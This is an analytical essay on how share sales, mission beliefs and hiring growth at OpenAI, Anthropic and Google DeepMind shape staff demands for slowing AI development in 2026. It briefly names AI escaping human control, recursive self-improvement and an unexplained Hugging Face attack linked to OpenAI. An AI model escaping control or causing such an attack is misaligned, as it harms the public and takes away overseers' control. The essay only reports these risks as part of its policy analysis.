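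Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares in August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). OpenAI bought the shares with its own money, whereas outside investors had paid in the two previous sales. reporter.gr's *OpenAI* names Thrive Capital, SoftBank and three others as the buyers in one of those sales, in October 2025.

| Sale | Amount | Price or valuation | Basis for the figures |
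|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic buyback, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Press report by The Information |
| OpenAI tender offer, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Press reports; an unnamed person for the buyers |
| Anthropic tender offer, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share | Company filing |
| OpenAI buyback, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Unnamed people; CNBC confirmed the sale |
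| Anthropic public offering, November 2026 | $81 billion, nearly all sold by the company | $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion | Announced price |

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. In September, Altman said that going public that year would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. The delay means employees must wait longer to sell their shares on the open market, though many had been able to sell some only weeks earlier.

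Google DeepMind's staff receive stock units in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's staff receive units in Meta. These typically vest in installments over about four years, and staff can sell the vested shares without a tender offer. The shares also give staff a stake in a huge advertising business, which would keep earning money if AI development slowed.

### What a slowdown would cost an employee

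Suppose an employee holds $5 million in her lab's shares. If the lab slows down alone and its value falls by 20 percent, she loses $1 million. If all the leading labs slow down together and her lab's value falls by 5 percent, she loses $250,000. She has a financial reason to oppose either slowdown, but she loses four times as much if her lab slows down alone.

These percentages are invented, and a coordinated slowdown could easily cost more than 5 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A slowdown would reduce income from new models but not those bills. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which the signers of the July petition wanted to be able to pace.

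A coordinated slowdown might spare every lab some of the expense of keeping up, and it could even raise the leading company's value by making its lead more secure. It is safer to assume only that slowing alone costs a lab more than slowing together, because the lab also loses customers to its competitors.

How much staff could lose from a slowdown also depends on the kind of equity they hold. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.89 a share. With the stock at $83, a 20 percent fall would reduce the value of such an option by about 21 percent, almost the same as for a share. An option to buy at $70 would be worth $13 a share if exercised at $83, but after a 20 percent fall the holder would gain nothing by exercising it. Recent hires with options like that could therefore lose a much larger share of their equity's value if a slowdown lowered the stock price.

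An employee may also think a slowdown makes her safer. Suppose she would pay $100,000 to reduce her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Leaving aside what she would give to protect other people, the two slowdowns then compare as follows:

| | Unilateral slowdown | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the company's value | 20% | 5% |
| Loss on $5 million of shares | $1 million | $250,000 |
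| Reduction in her risk that would make up for the loss | 10 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |

An employee who puts her risk from AI at 10 percent, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, would find a coordinated slowdown worth the money it cost her if it removed a quarter of that risk. A slowdown by her lab alone would have to remove all of the risk to be worth it, which it cannot do while other labs continue. She could therefore support a coordinated slowdown and oppose a unilateral one without being greedy or inconsistent.

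Her own signature, however, hardly changes the chance of either slowdown. If 1,000 colleagues have already signed a petition, adding her name might cost her a few dollars in expected share value. Equity is more likely to influence her indirectly, by making her more receptive to arguments against a slowdown or reluctant to upset colleagues who own shares. It should matter more for a strike or a mass resignation, where each person who joins risks a great deal of money.

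### What the demands of 2026 can show

Most staff campaigns in 2026 made demands that would barely have affected the value of the signers' shares. If giving up classified military work had cut Alphabet's value by 0.1 percent, a Google employee with $5 million in stock would have lost $5,000. A loss of that size is a weaker reason to stay silent than the risk of dismissal. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's political donations were not asking the company to give up any revenue.

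The July petition fits the equity explanation better, since the signers asked for help with an international arrangement, not for their own labs to stop. The September requests for a pause fit it less well. Some employees asked executives to stop development until it had proper safeguards, when Anthropic was two months from its offering. It is unclear whether they wanted their own company to stop alone, but if they did, they were asking for the most expensive kind of slowdown at a time when it would be especially expensive.

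Competition alone could produce the same pattern of demands. The Irish Times points out that Chinese start-ups have built competitive models, so American companies might fall behind if they slowed down. A researcher who thinks her lab is more careful than its rivals has good reason to keep it ahead, whether or not she owns shares. If a pause at one lab merely changed which company built a dangerous system first, it would be a poor choice even for someone who cared only about safety.

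Jacob Coxon's position somewhat supports this explanation. He lost his stake in Anthropic when he resigned in September, yet he still favored a joint slowdown or government action over a pause at Anthropic alone. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly, so protecting the shares' value was evidently not his priority.

Separating the two explanations would require asking employees with different holdings the same questions. If equity matters, staff who have sold most of their shares should be more likely to support a unilateral slowdown than otherwise similar colleagues who have not, whereas selling should make no difference if only competition matters.

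Anthropic's restrictions on selling shares could provide such a test. The employee with $5 million could sell $500,000 of her shares on the first day and another $1.75 million early in 2027. She would then have $2.75 million in shares, and a 20 percent fall would cost her $550,000 instead of $1 million. An anonymous survey before and after the second sale could show whether employees' views change as their financial exposure falls. The survey would need to include the same people both times, because staff who choose to keep their shares probably already have more faith in the company.

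A slowdown at DeepMind might cut Alphabet's value by only 5 percent, because so much of Alphabet's revenue comes from elsewhere. If equity were the main influence, DeepMind researchers should be more willing than Anthropic's to support their lab slowing down alone. They signed the July petition at a much lower rate, but that is weak evidence against this prediction, because the petition was for a coordinated effort and Google had not endorsed it.

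### Employees who can afford to leave

Equity can also make staff more independent. An employee who has already sold several million dollars of stock can risk her job more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa. Tender offers reward staff for a rising valuation, but they also give them the financial security to criticize the company or quit.

Some of the people with the most to lose have been among the most outspoken, including the chief scientists and Anthropic co-founders who signed the July petition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab was ready to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Financial Express. Their wealth may explain this frankness, but so may their seniority, which makes them hard to dismiss.

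But if wealthy critics leave, fewer worried staff remain inside the lab. Share sales may also encourage people to stay, because those who can sell some of their shares have less reason to accept a competitor's offer. Meta has made OpenAI staff offers worth more than $100 million, and reporter.gr describes OpenAI's share sales partly as a way of keeping staff.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google and elsewhere over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

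The size of his grant is not public. If it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, he could have collected $500,000 for the first six months by staying until November. He gave up that money, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. But he had kept his OpenAI equity, so it is less clear how much he sacrificed relative to his wealth. His choice also cannot show what thousands of colleagues would do, and most of them have stayed.

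### Pledges to give equity away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings as about 1.7 billion shares, including certain options. These were worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price, so the pledges would cover $113 billion and leave the founders an average of about $4 billion each. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as statements of intent.

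If a founder keeps the pledge, a 20 percent fall in the share price costs him $4 billion, of which he would have kept about $800 million for himself. The pledge reduces his personal interest in speed but still leaves him a large one, although the money may no longer make much practical difference to him.

A pledge may also give him a new reason to care about the share price, because the remaining $3.2 billion of the loss would come out of his donations. Someone who plans to fund AI safety research or global health could argue that a higher valuation lets him do more good, and might oppose a slowdown with a clearer conscience than an ordinary shareholder would. A binding pledge to a cause that does not depend on the donor's judgment of the company would weaken the personal motive but not the charitable one.

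Employees can face the same conflict. In its early years, Anthropic's job ads offered to match equity donations three to one, on up to half of a grant. Staff who accepted gave up their claim to the donated shares, but any rise in the share price then added more to their chosen charities than it would have added to their own wealth.

### What an accident would cost shareholders

A lab's carelessness could also cost its shareholders money. Suppose a serious accident would halve the company's value. The employee with $5 million would lose $2.5 million. A safety measure that lowers the share price by 1 percent costs her $50,000, so it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the accident by two percentage points. Outside testing or better monitoring might well reduce the risk by that much.

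Suppose an accident would cost an employee $2.5 million in equity. A unilateral slowdown that costs her $1 million would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of that accident by at least 40 percentage points. Equity can therefore lead staff to favor cheap precautions but oppose a long pause.

Shareholders also bear only part of the damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, a sum it can afford. But if an AI system caused more damage than the whole company is worth, shareholders would lose their investment and other people would bear the rest. The share price is therefore least useful as a guide to safety for the disasters that worry lab staff most.

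NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even when that reduces shareholder value in the near term. Employees with equity accepted the same terms, so they can hardly claim that a costly safety decision broke a promise to them. But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, which would make the most expensive of those decisions unlikely.

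### OpenAI's former exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could use equity to keep former employees quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

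Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI a second way to pressure former employees, by excluding them from tender offers and leaving them with valuable shares they might be unable to sell. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause, though his signature was on documents that contained it.

Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the promise not to criticize the company from those papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Former employees could sell equity alongside current ones in August 2026.

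OpenAI's old exit agreements make it harder to judge what staff thought in the months after Altman's return. A researcher who left over safety early in 2024 could lose a fortune by explaining why, so the silence of people who left then is poor evidence that they were content. The agreements did not stop current employees from organizing, but they kept those employees from hearing why colleagues had left.

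OpenAI still has some influence over its critics' finances because, until its shares trade publicly, it largely decides when shareholders can next sell. It has now bought shares with its own cash, so it does not need an outside investor's agreement to hold a sale. Its staff also remain bound by confidentiality rules.

### Whether employee shareholders take more risk

Research on other industries has produced mixed results. *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) found that listed American companies in which employees held a substantial block of the votes took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than other firms. A likely reason is that employees depend on the same company for their wages and much of their savings, so they have more to lose from its failure than a diversified investor does.

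Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies that gave more options to ordinary employees innovated more, as measured by patents and citations. They attributed this mainly to a greater willingness to take risks. An option holder gains if the share price soars but loses only the option if the price collapses, which encourages ambitious bets.

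Most of Anthropic's options no longer encourage their holders to take risks, because the exercise price is so far below the share price that holders have nearly as much to lose as shareholders do. On this evidence, equity should make lab staff more protective of their company.

A risk to the company is different from a risk to the public. Releasing a model on schedule may protect a lab's finances but endanger everyone else, and a unilateral pause may do the opposite. Shareholders who are cautious about the company's finances would therefore oppose the pause. The letter that brought Altman back in 2023 fits this pattern, to the extent that its signers were trying to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

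Anthropic's employees may be able to act on such preferences by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees elect a majority of the board and have no financial interest in the company.

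OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat a board with no financial stake in the outcome. If Anthropic's trustees tried to slow the company down alone, and the founders disagreed, employees could help overrule the trustees without risking their jobs. Nearly all of those employees would own shares that the slowdown would make less valuable.

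## How belief in the company's mission affects what staff ask for

Mission belief is an employee's conviction that it is good for the world for their company to build advanced AI, or better than leaving it to others. This belief can motivate people as strongly as money does, but it doesn't determine whether they favor safety or speed. Two employees can hold it equally sincerely, yet one may want the next model sooner and the other may want every lab to slow down.

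### Three arguments from the mission

The argument from benefits leads most directly to speed:

1. Advanced AI will cure diseases and make people much richer.
2. Every year without it, people die whom it could have saved.
3. Delay therefore costs lives, so the lab should move as fast as it can.

An employee who worries more about the dangers may hold the careful-leader argument:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone.
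2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever this lab does.
3. The world will be safer if the most careful developer gets there first.
4. A careful lab therefore has to stay ahead.

The joint-slowdown argument starts from the same danger:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent that, and even a careful lab will cut corners in a race.
3. One lab cannot end the race by stopping.
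4. All the labs therefore have to slow down together.

People who hold these arguments would respond differently to the choices that staff have faced or may face:

| | Unilateral slowdown | Coordinated slowdown | Removal of the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose, unless the chief executive is causing delays |
| Careful leader | Oppose while less careful rivals are close behind | Support if it binds those rivals | Oppose if it would weaken the lab; support if the chief executive has become careless |
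| Joint slowdown | Divided: it may set an example or merely change who leads | Support | Support if the chief executive stands in the way of an agreement |

The benefits of advanced AI don't by themselves justify opposing a delay. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million / 8 billion). An employee who accepts those figures and still opposes any delay must think that the danger is tiny or that another year would hardly reduce it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially if labs spent it on alignment, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

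The careful-leader argument depends on how much worse the rival is. Take a lab with a 60 percent chance of building a dangerous system before its only competitor. If the lab gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and if the competitor does, it is 20 percent. The overall risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

By slowing down, the lab could reduce its own figure to 6 percent, but its chance of being first would fall to 30 percent. The overall risk would rise to

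0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.8%.

With these invented numbers, slowing down alone makes the world less safe. But if the competitor's figure were 12 percent instead of 20, slowing down would reduce the overall risk from 10.8 to 10.2 percent. The break-even point is 14 percent, so a fairly small error in the competitor's figure can reverse the conclusion.

Lab employees find it hard to avoid that error because they see their own company's precautions up close and their rivals' mostly from outside. Staff at every lab can believe that theirs is the careful one, but they can't all be right. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead.

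Rosie Campbell used a version of the careful-leader argument in November 2023, when she signed the letter supporting Altman because she expected Microsoft to be less committed to safety than OpenAI. An employee who wants a joint slowdown, however, could welcome a chief executive's removal. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would like their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but Altman and Amodei deeply distrust each other, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters. Replacing one of them might make an agreement easier, though the successor would face the same competitors and investors.

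### Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised" what is at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly (Financial Express), which is the careful-leader argument.

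Coxon objects that Anthropic's staff have given up on the alternatives too easily. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". According to a Turkish version of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also asked researchers at every lab whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway. That question challenges the second step of the argument, because the race might stop being inevitable if enough researchers refused to treat it that way.

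Coxon's comparison is one person's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he was predicting how the race would affect it. Some people at OpenAI had clearly thought hard about the stakes. Two days before Coxon resigned, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But Coxon wrote "many", not "all", and one essay by the chief scientist doesn't show how thousands of his colleagues think.

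Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic "is trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. He later explained that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

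Hubinger and Coxon agreed that the danger was grave and that Anthropic had no solution, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. They seem to have disagreed about whether working at a careful lab improves the outcome. Asking them only for the probability of catastrophe would not have revealed this difference.

Earlier departures show that people can lose faith in a company without losing faith in the idea of a careful lab. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* collects the reasons departing researchers gave in public. Carroll Wainwright said that his trust in OpenAI's mission had declined significantly. Richard Ngo found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world. Todor Markov, who left in June 2024, feared that OpenAI's charter could become a smokescreen with no control over commercial decisions. By July 2026, Markov was working at Anthropic.

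### What other staff say about the danger

Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for a joint slowdown in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition. He compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that no company or country is willing to stop alone and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic made the same point about unilateral action: "We can't do this unless everyone does."

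Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Few other signers said this so directly. His colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

Other signers were more hesitant about slowing down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought some capabilities might justify pacing, but hoped the tools for it would not be "expansive or excessive". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should not mean less research and development. She wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety research.

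It is much harder to find a named lab employee who argues in public for going faster. Most of the evidence that staff hold this view comes from anonymous interviews and surveys.

### What surveys can add

There seems to be no published survey of a random sample of lab employees about the pace of AI development. The nearest substitute is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited (14 percent). Seven worked at frontier labs and four others had done so before. The interviewers found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, so they were likely to have thought about the subject already.

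Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to this automation, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. All the participants at frontier labs said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Several also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. Belief in the mission may therefore result partly from whom the labs attract and what their leaders talk about.

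The interviewers asked about "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. They did not ask directly whether labs should slow down. Participants were divided on red lines. One lab researcher feared that fixed thresholds could mean "actively harming ourselves" by banning future progress, a worry close to the argument from benefits. Another thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was obeying the rules. Almost all the participants favored more transparency, which would not change the pace of development.

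Seven lab researchers are too few to settle anything. Even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed on some point, about a third of all lab researchers could still have disagreed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals on when people should build artificial general intelligence. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and apparently 36 percent of them preferred rapid development. The published percentages for occupation fit 86 answers better than 111. That would mean the industry group had 14 people, five of whom preferred rapid development. The industry category also covered any engineer or researcher in AI or a related field, so some or all of the five may never have worked at a frontier lab.

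General surveys of AI researchers are larger but even less specific to the labs. Fortune (2026) compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The comparison is loose because Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, but the survey suggests that a 10 percent estimate was not unusual among researchers four years before Coxon resigned.

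A useful survey of lab staff would include separate questions on the parts of each argument: how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they think their lab is more careful than its rivals, whether they think a binding agreement is possible, and what they would want their lab to do without one.

### Why public statements give a distorted picture

People with strong views are more likely to post, sign, comment or resign than colleagues who are unsure. A small difference in how many staff are worried can therefore look like a large one. Consider an imaginary lab with 1,000 employees:

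| View | Employees | Share who speak publicly | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried about the pace | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Unsure or mildly worried | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Want to go faster | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Only a tenth of the staff are very worried, but two-thirds of the people who speak are. Just as many staff want speed, but few of them speak because they have little reason to demand what their employer is already doing. Journalists add to the distortion by quoting the most alarming of the 30.

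Fear of sounding foolish, however, can keep people from voicing their worries. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times (reprinted in The Irish Times) that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". Coxon had made the same point about executives and senior researchers. An anonymous signer at Anthropic wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four. So the public speakers are probably more worried than the average employee, but some of them may be understating how worried they are.

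### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed beliefs

Some people changed their minds in 2026. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark wrote that for the first time he was wondering whether things were moving too fast, according to Reporter.gr. Paul Christiano of OpenAI's nonprofit board began his warning about a loss of control in the very near term with "I now believe" (Ghaffary). Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote in a comment on the July petition that progress was "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago", and Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace a shock.

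Kaufmann and Rahtz, though, were reacting to the speed of progress, not to a particular incident. Of the 70 people who commented on their signatures, only one, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the others may have commented before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The causes are even harder to separate in September, because within days OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that a more powerful model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A researcher who became frightened that week may have been reacting to the models' abilities rather than to what had gone wrong.

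There is better evidence that many employees already held these beliefs. In interviews almost a year before the attack, 20 of 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the gravest risks. Coxon had signed the July petition, and he described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. When he went public, a colleague wrote that they had all been saying the same thing. Leahy called the many statements that followed "a bit of a dam break", which is consistent with people having held back for years.

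The incidents probably changed opinions about what to do more than about how dangerous AI is. Amodei had already put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. But in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to act as coherent agents or carry out serious cyberattacks, he saw little sense in a slowdown. By September 2026 he called the situation "totally different". Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible. An employee who came to share that view could move from the careful-leader argument to the joint-slowdown argument without changing her estimate of the risk.

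## Who works at the labs and who organizes

A staff organization's demands depend on who belongs to it, and employees who join a campaign over AI risk are probably more worried than colleagues who don't. Safety researchers are a small part of companies that now employ thousands of people, many of them in sales, finance and operations. A group made up mainly of researchers can favor a slowdown even if most of the lab's staff do not. Two recent proposals for organizing lab employees would create roughly this kind of group, which might have real influence but could not claim to speak for the workforce.

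### Growth since 2023

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI at 770 employees late in 2023, up from 375 that February, and Anthropic at 300, up from 85 at the start of the year. In March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose account Fortune (2026) relayed. Anthropic has reached 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' summary of the filing for its public offering, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

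| | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | No figure | About 4,500 in March |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | About 940 | About 5,300 in September |

At most 770 of OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March 2026, or 17 percent, were at the company when staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Even if the letter showed exactly what staff wanted then, it is a poor guide to what the 2026 workforce wants. At Anthropic, at most 6 percent of the September 2026 staff were there at the end of 2023.

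Outside estimates of headcount vary widely. If OpenAI hired at a steady rate toward its target, it had about 6,100 people when the July petition came out, but Trask counted 10,473 on LinkedIn. The 330 OpenAI employees who signed on the first day would be 5.4 percent of the lower figure, or 3.2 percent of Trask's. Using the lower figure would raise the share across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from about 5 percent to about 6, still below Wang's guess of 8 to 10 percent for the frontier labs.

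The Information put Anthropic at around 3,000 people in May 2026. That figure was probably already out of date, because the company would have had to add about 500 people a month to reach 5,300 by the end of September.

### What the staff do

The labs do not seem to publish how many of their employees work on safety. The best available split for any of them comes from Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), an estimate by a company that studies workforces through public professional data:

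| Function at Anthropic, June 2026 | Share of staff | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 29% | 1,400 |
| Finance and operations | 34% | 1,600 |
| Sales and marketing | 36% | 1,700 |

The table has no row for research or safety. Most researchers are presumably counted under engineering, but some could be in any row because titles like "Member of Technical Staff" are so vague.

The totals are also unreliable. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic had 1,341 employees at the end of 2024, 43 percent more than the company reported. It also places 133 people in Sub-Saharan Africa at a median salary of $14,000, which suggests it counts some contractors, or people who merely name Anthropic in their profiles. If most of the miscounted people are outside engineering, the technical share is higher than 29 percent.

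Still, even a large error would leave researchers a minority of Anthropic's staff. Safety researchers must be a smaller minority, because they are only some of the researchers.

The proportion of safety staff at OpenAI is probably shrinking too. Fortune reported that most of the 3,500 planned hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, as OpenAI competed for corporate customers. Some of the new researchers may work on safety, but the proportion will fall unless OpenAI expands its safety teams as quickly as the rest of the company.

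Growth also limits how much any group of recruits can shift a company's overall opinion. Twenty cautious researchers would have made up almost a quarter of Anthropic's staff at the start of 2023, but 0.4 percent in September 2026.

### Where cautious staff go

People who lose trust in one lab often move to another, taking their opinions with them. Anthropic began this way, when all seven of its co-founders left OpenAI in 2020. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy.

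The departures of 2024 continued the pattern. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and its work on controlling future AI systems, left in May. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that John Schulman, who had taken over the team's work, followed Leike to Anthropic in August, writing that he wanted to "deepen [his] focus on AI alignment".

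Not every departure that year was about safety. OpenAI's vice president of consumer product left around the same time as Schulman. Other safety staff, such as Rosie Campbell, left without going to a competitor. But by September 2024, the employees whose names were missing from the leaked copy of the November 2023 letter had left at more than five times the rate of its early signers, as one would expect if discontented staff were more likely to leave.

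These examples show which way safety researchers moved, but not how many did. A proper measure would count the moves in each direction between each pair of labs and compare them with the same counts for other researchers, who also change jobs for money or a better project.

Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees, 390 of whom favor a slowdown, including 90 of the 100 safety staff. Forty of the first lab's 90 then move to the second. This sorting lowers support for a slowdown from 39 to 36 percent at the first lab and raises it to 41 percent at the second. Neither change would decide a vote. But the first lab now has only 50 safety staff who favor a slowdown, while the second has 130. If those are the people most likely to start a petition or recruit colleagues, the first lab has lost almost half of its potential organizers.

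When cautious employees leave a lab they distrust for one they trust, the second lab may not gain as much organized pressure as the first loses. Employees who chose a company because they trust its leaders have less reason to confront them. Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic for its reputation and resigned within months, but he was unusual.

### The letters of 2024

Two public letters from 2024 are early examples of organizing by a small, self-selected group. In June, 13 people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind called on companies to protect employees who raise concerns about the risks of AI from retaliation. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking outside their companies, and that without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable to the public. Seven gave their names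 and six did not, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

The campaign is usually called "right to warn". Five of the 13 people who signed its letter were current employees. Four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and one worked at Google DeepMind and gave his name. The anonymity suggests that the OpenAI employees feared the retaliation the letter described, though four people are too few to show how common the fear was.

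In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it later that month. OpenAI had opposed the bill, so its current employees who supported it were contradicting their employer on specific legislation, a bigger step than endorsing a general statement about risk.

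Both letters were signed by a mix of current and former lab employees. Former employees can speak more freely and may know just as much, but they cannot refuse to train the next model. Only five of the right-to-warn campaign's 13 signers still worked at a lab and could withhold their labor. Neither letter is much use as a measure of staff opinion, since the signers were a tiny part of the industry even in 2024 and many of them were no longer staff.

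### How membership changes the result

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with the following views:

| Group | Employees | Share in favor of a slowdown | Number in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Other researchers | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 25% | 150 |
| **Whole company** | **1,000** | **39%** | **390** |
| **Safety staff and other researchers only** | **400** | **60%** | **240** |

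The whole company would vote against the slowdown by a wide margin, but the safety staff and researchers, voting alone, would approve it just as clearly. Whoever decides which employees belong to the staff organization can therefore decide whether it asks for speed or caution, without anyone changing their mind.

In this invented example, the group of 400 has a majority for a slowdown as long as more than 37 percent of the other researchers favor one. The whole company would have a majority only if support among the 600 people outside research rose from 25 percent to more than 43 percent. The views of researchers who do not work on safety therefore matter a great deal to an organization of researchers, but the surveys reveal the least about them.

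An organization open to everyone at a company can still have members who don't represent its staff as a whole. If 80 percent of the safety staff join, along with 30 percent of the researchers and 5 percent of everyone else, the organization has 200 members. Even if the members from each group hold the same opinions as their colleagues who didn't join, 62 percent of the organization will favor a slowdown. In practice the share would be higher, because people who favor a slowdown are more likely to join an organization that might demand one.

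Formal votes usually include more of the workforce. The coming union ballot at Google DeepMind covers its London office, and the voting shares that Anthropic created for its staff go to everyone except the co-founders. In the imaginary company, an electorate like that would be close to the 39 percent figure. Asking for a company-wide vote on a slowdown is therefore risky for an employee who wants one, since losing would give management a good argument for carrying on.

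### Informal groups of safety-minded staff

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that safety-minded employees organize without seeking official recognition as a union. American labor law protects "concerted activity", which can include just two workers acting together over their working conditions. Two people at OpenAI could therefore announce a safety union, or a research council if "union" sounded too hostile, and the company could not lawfully dismiss them just for belonging to it. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees interested in something like this.

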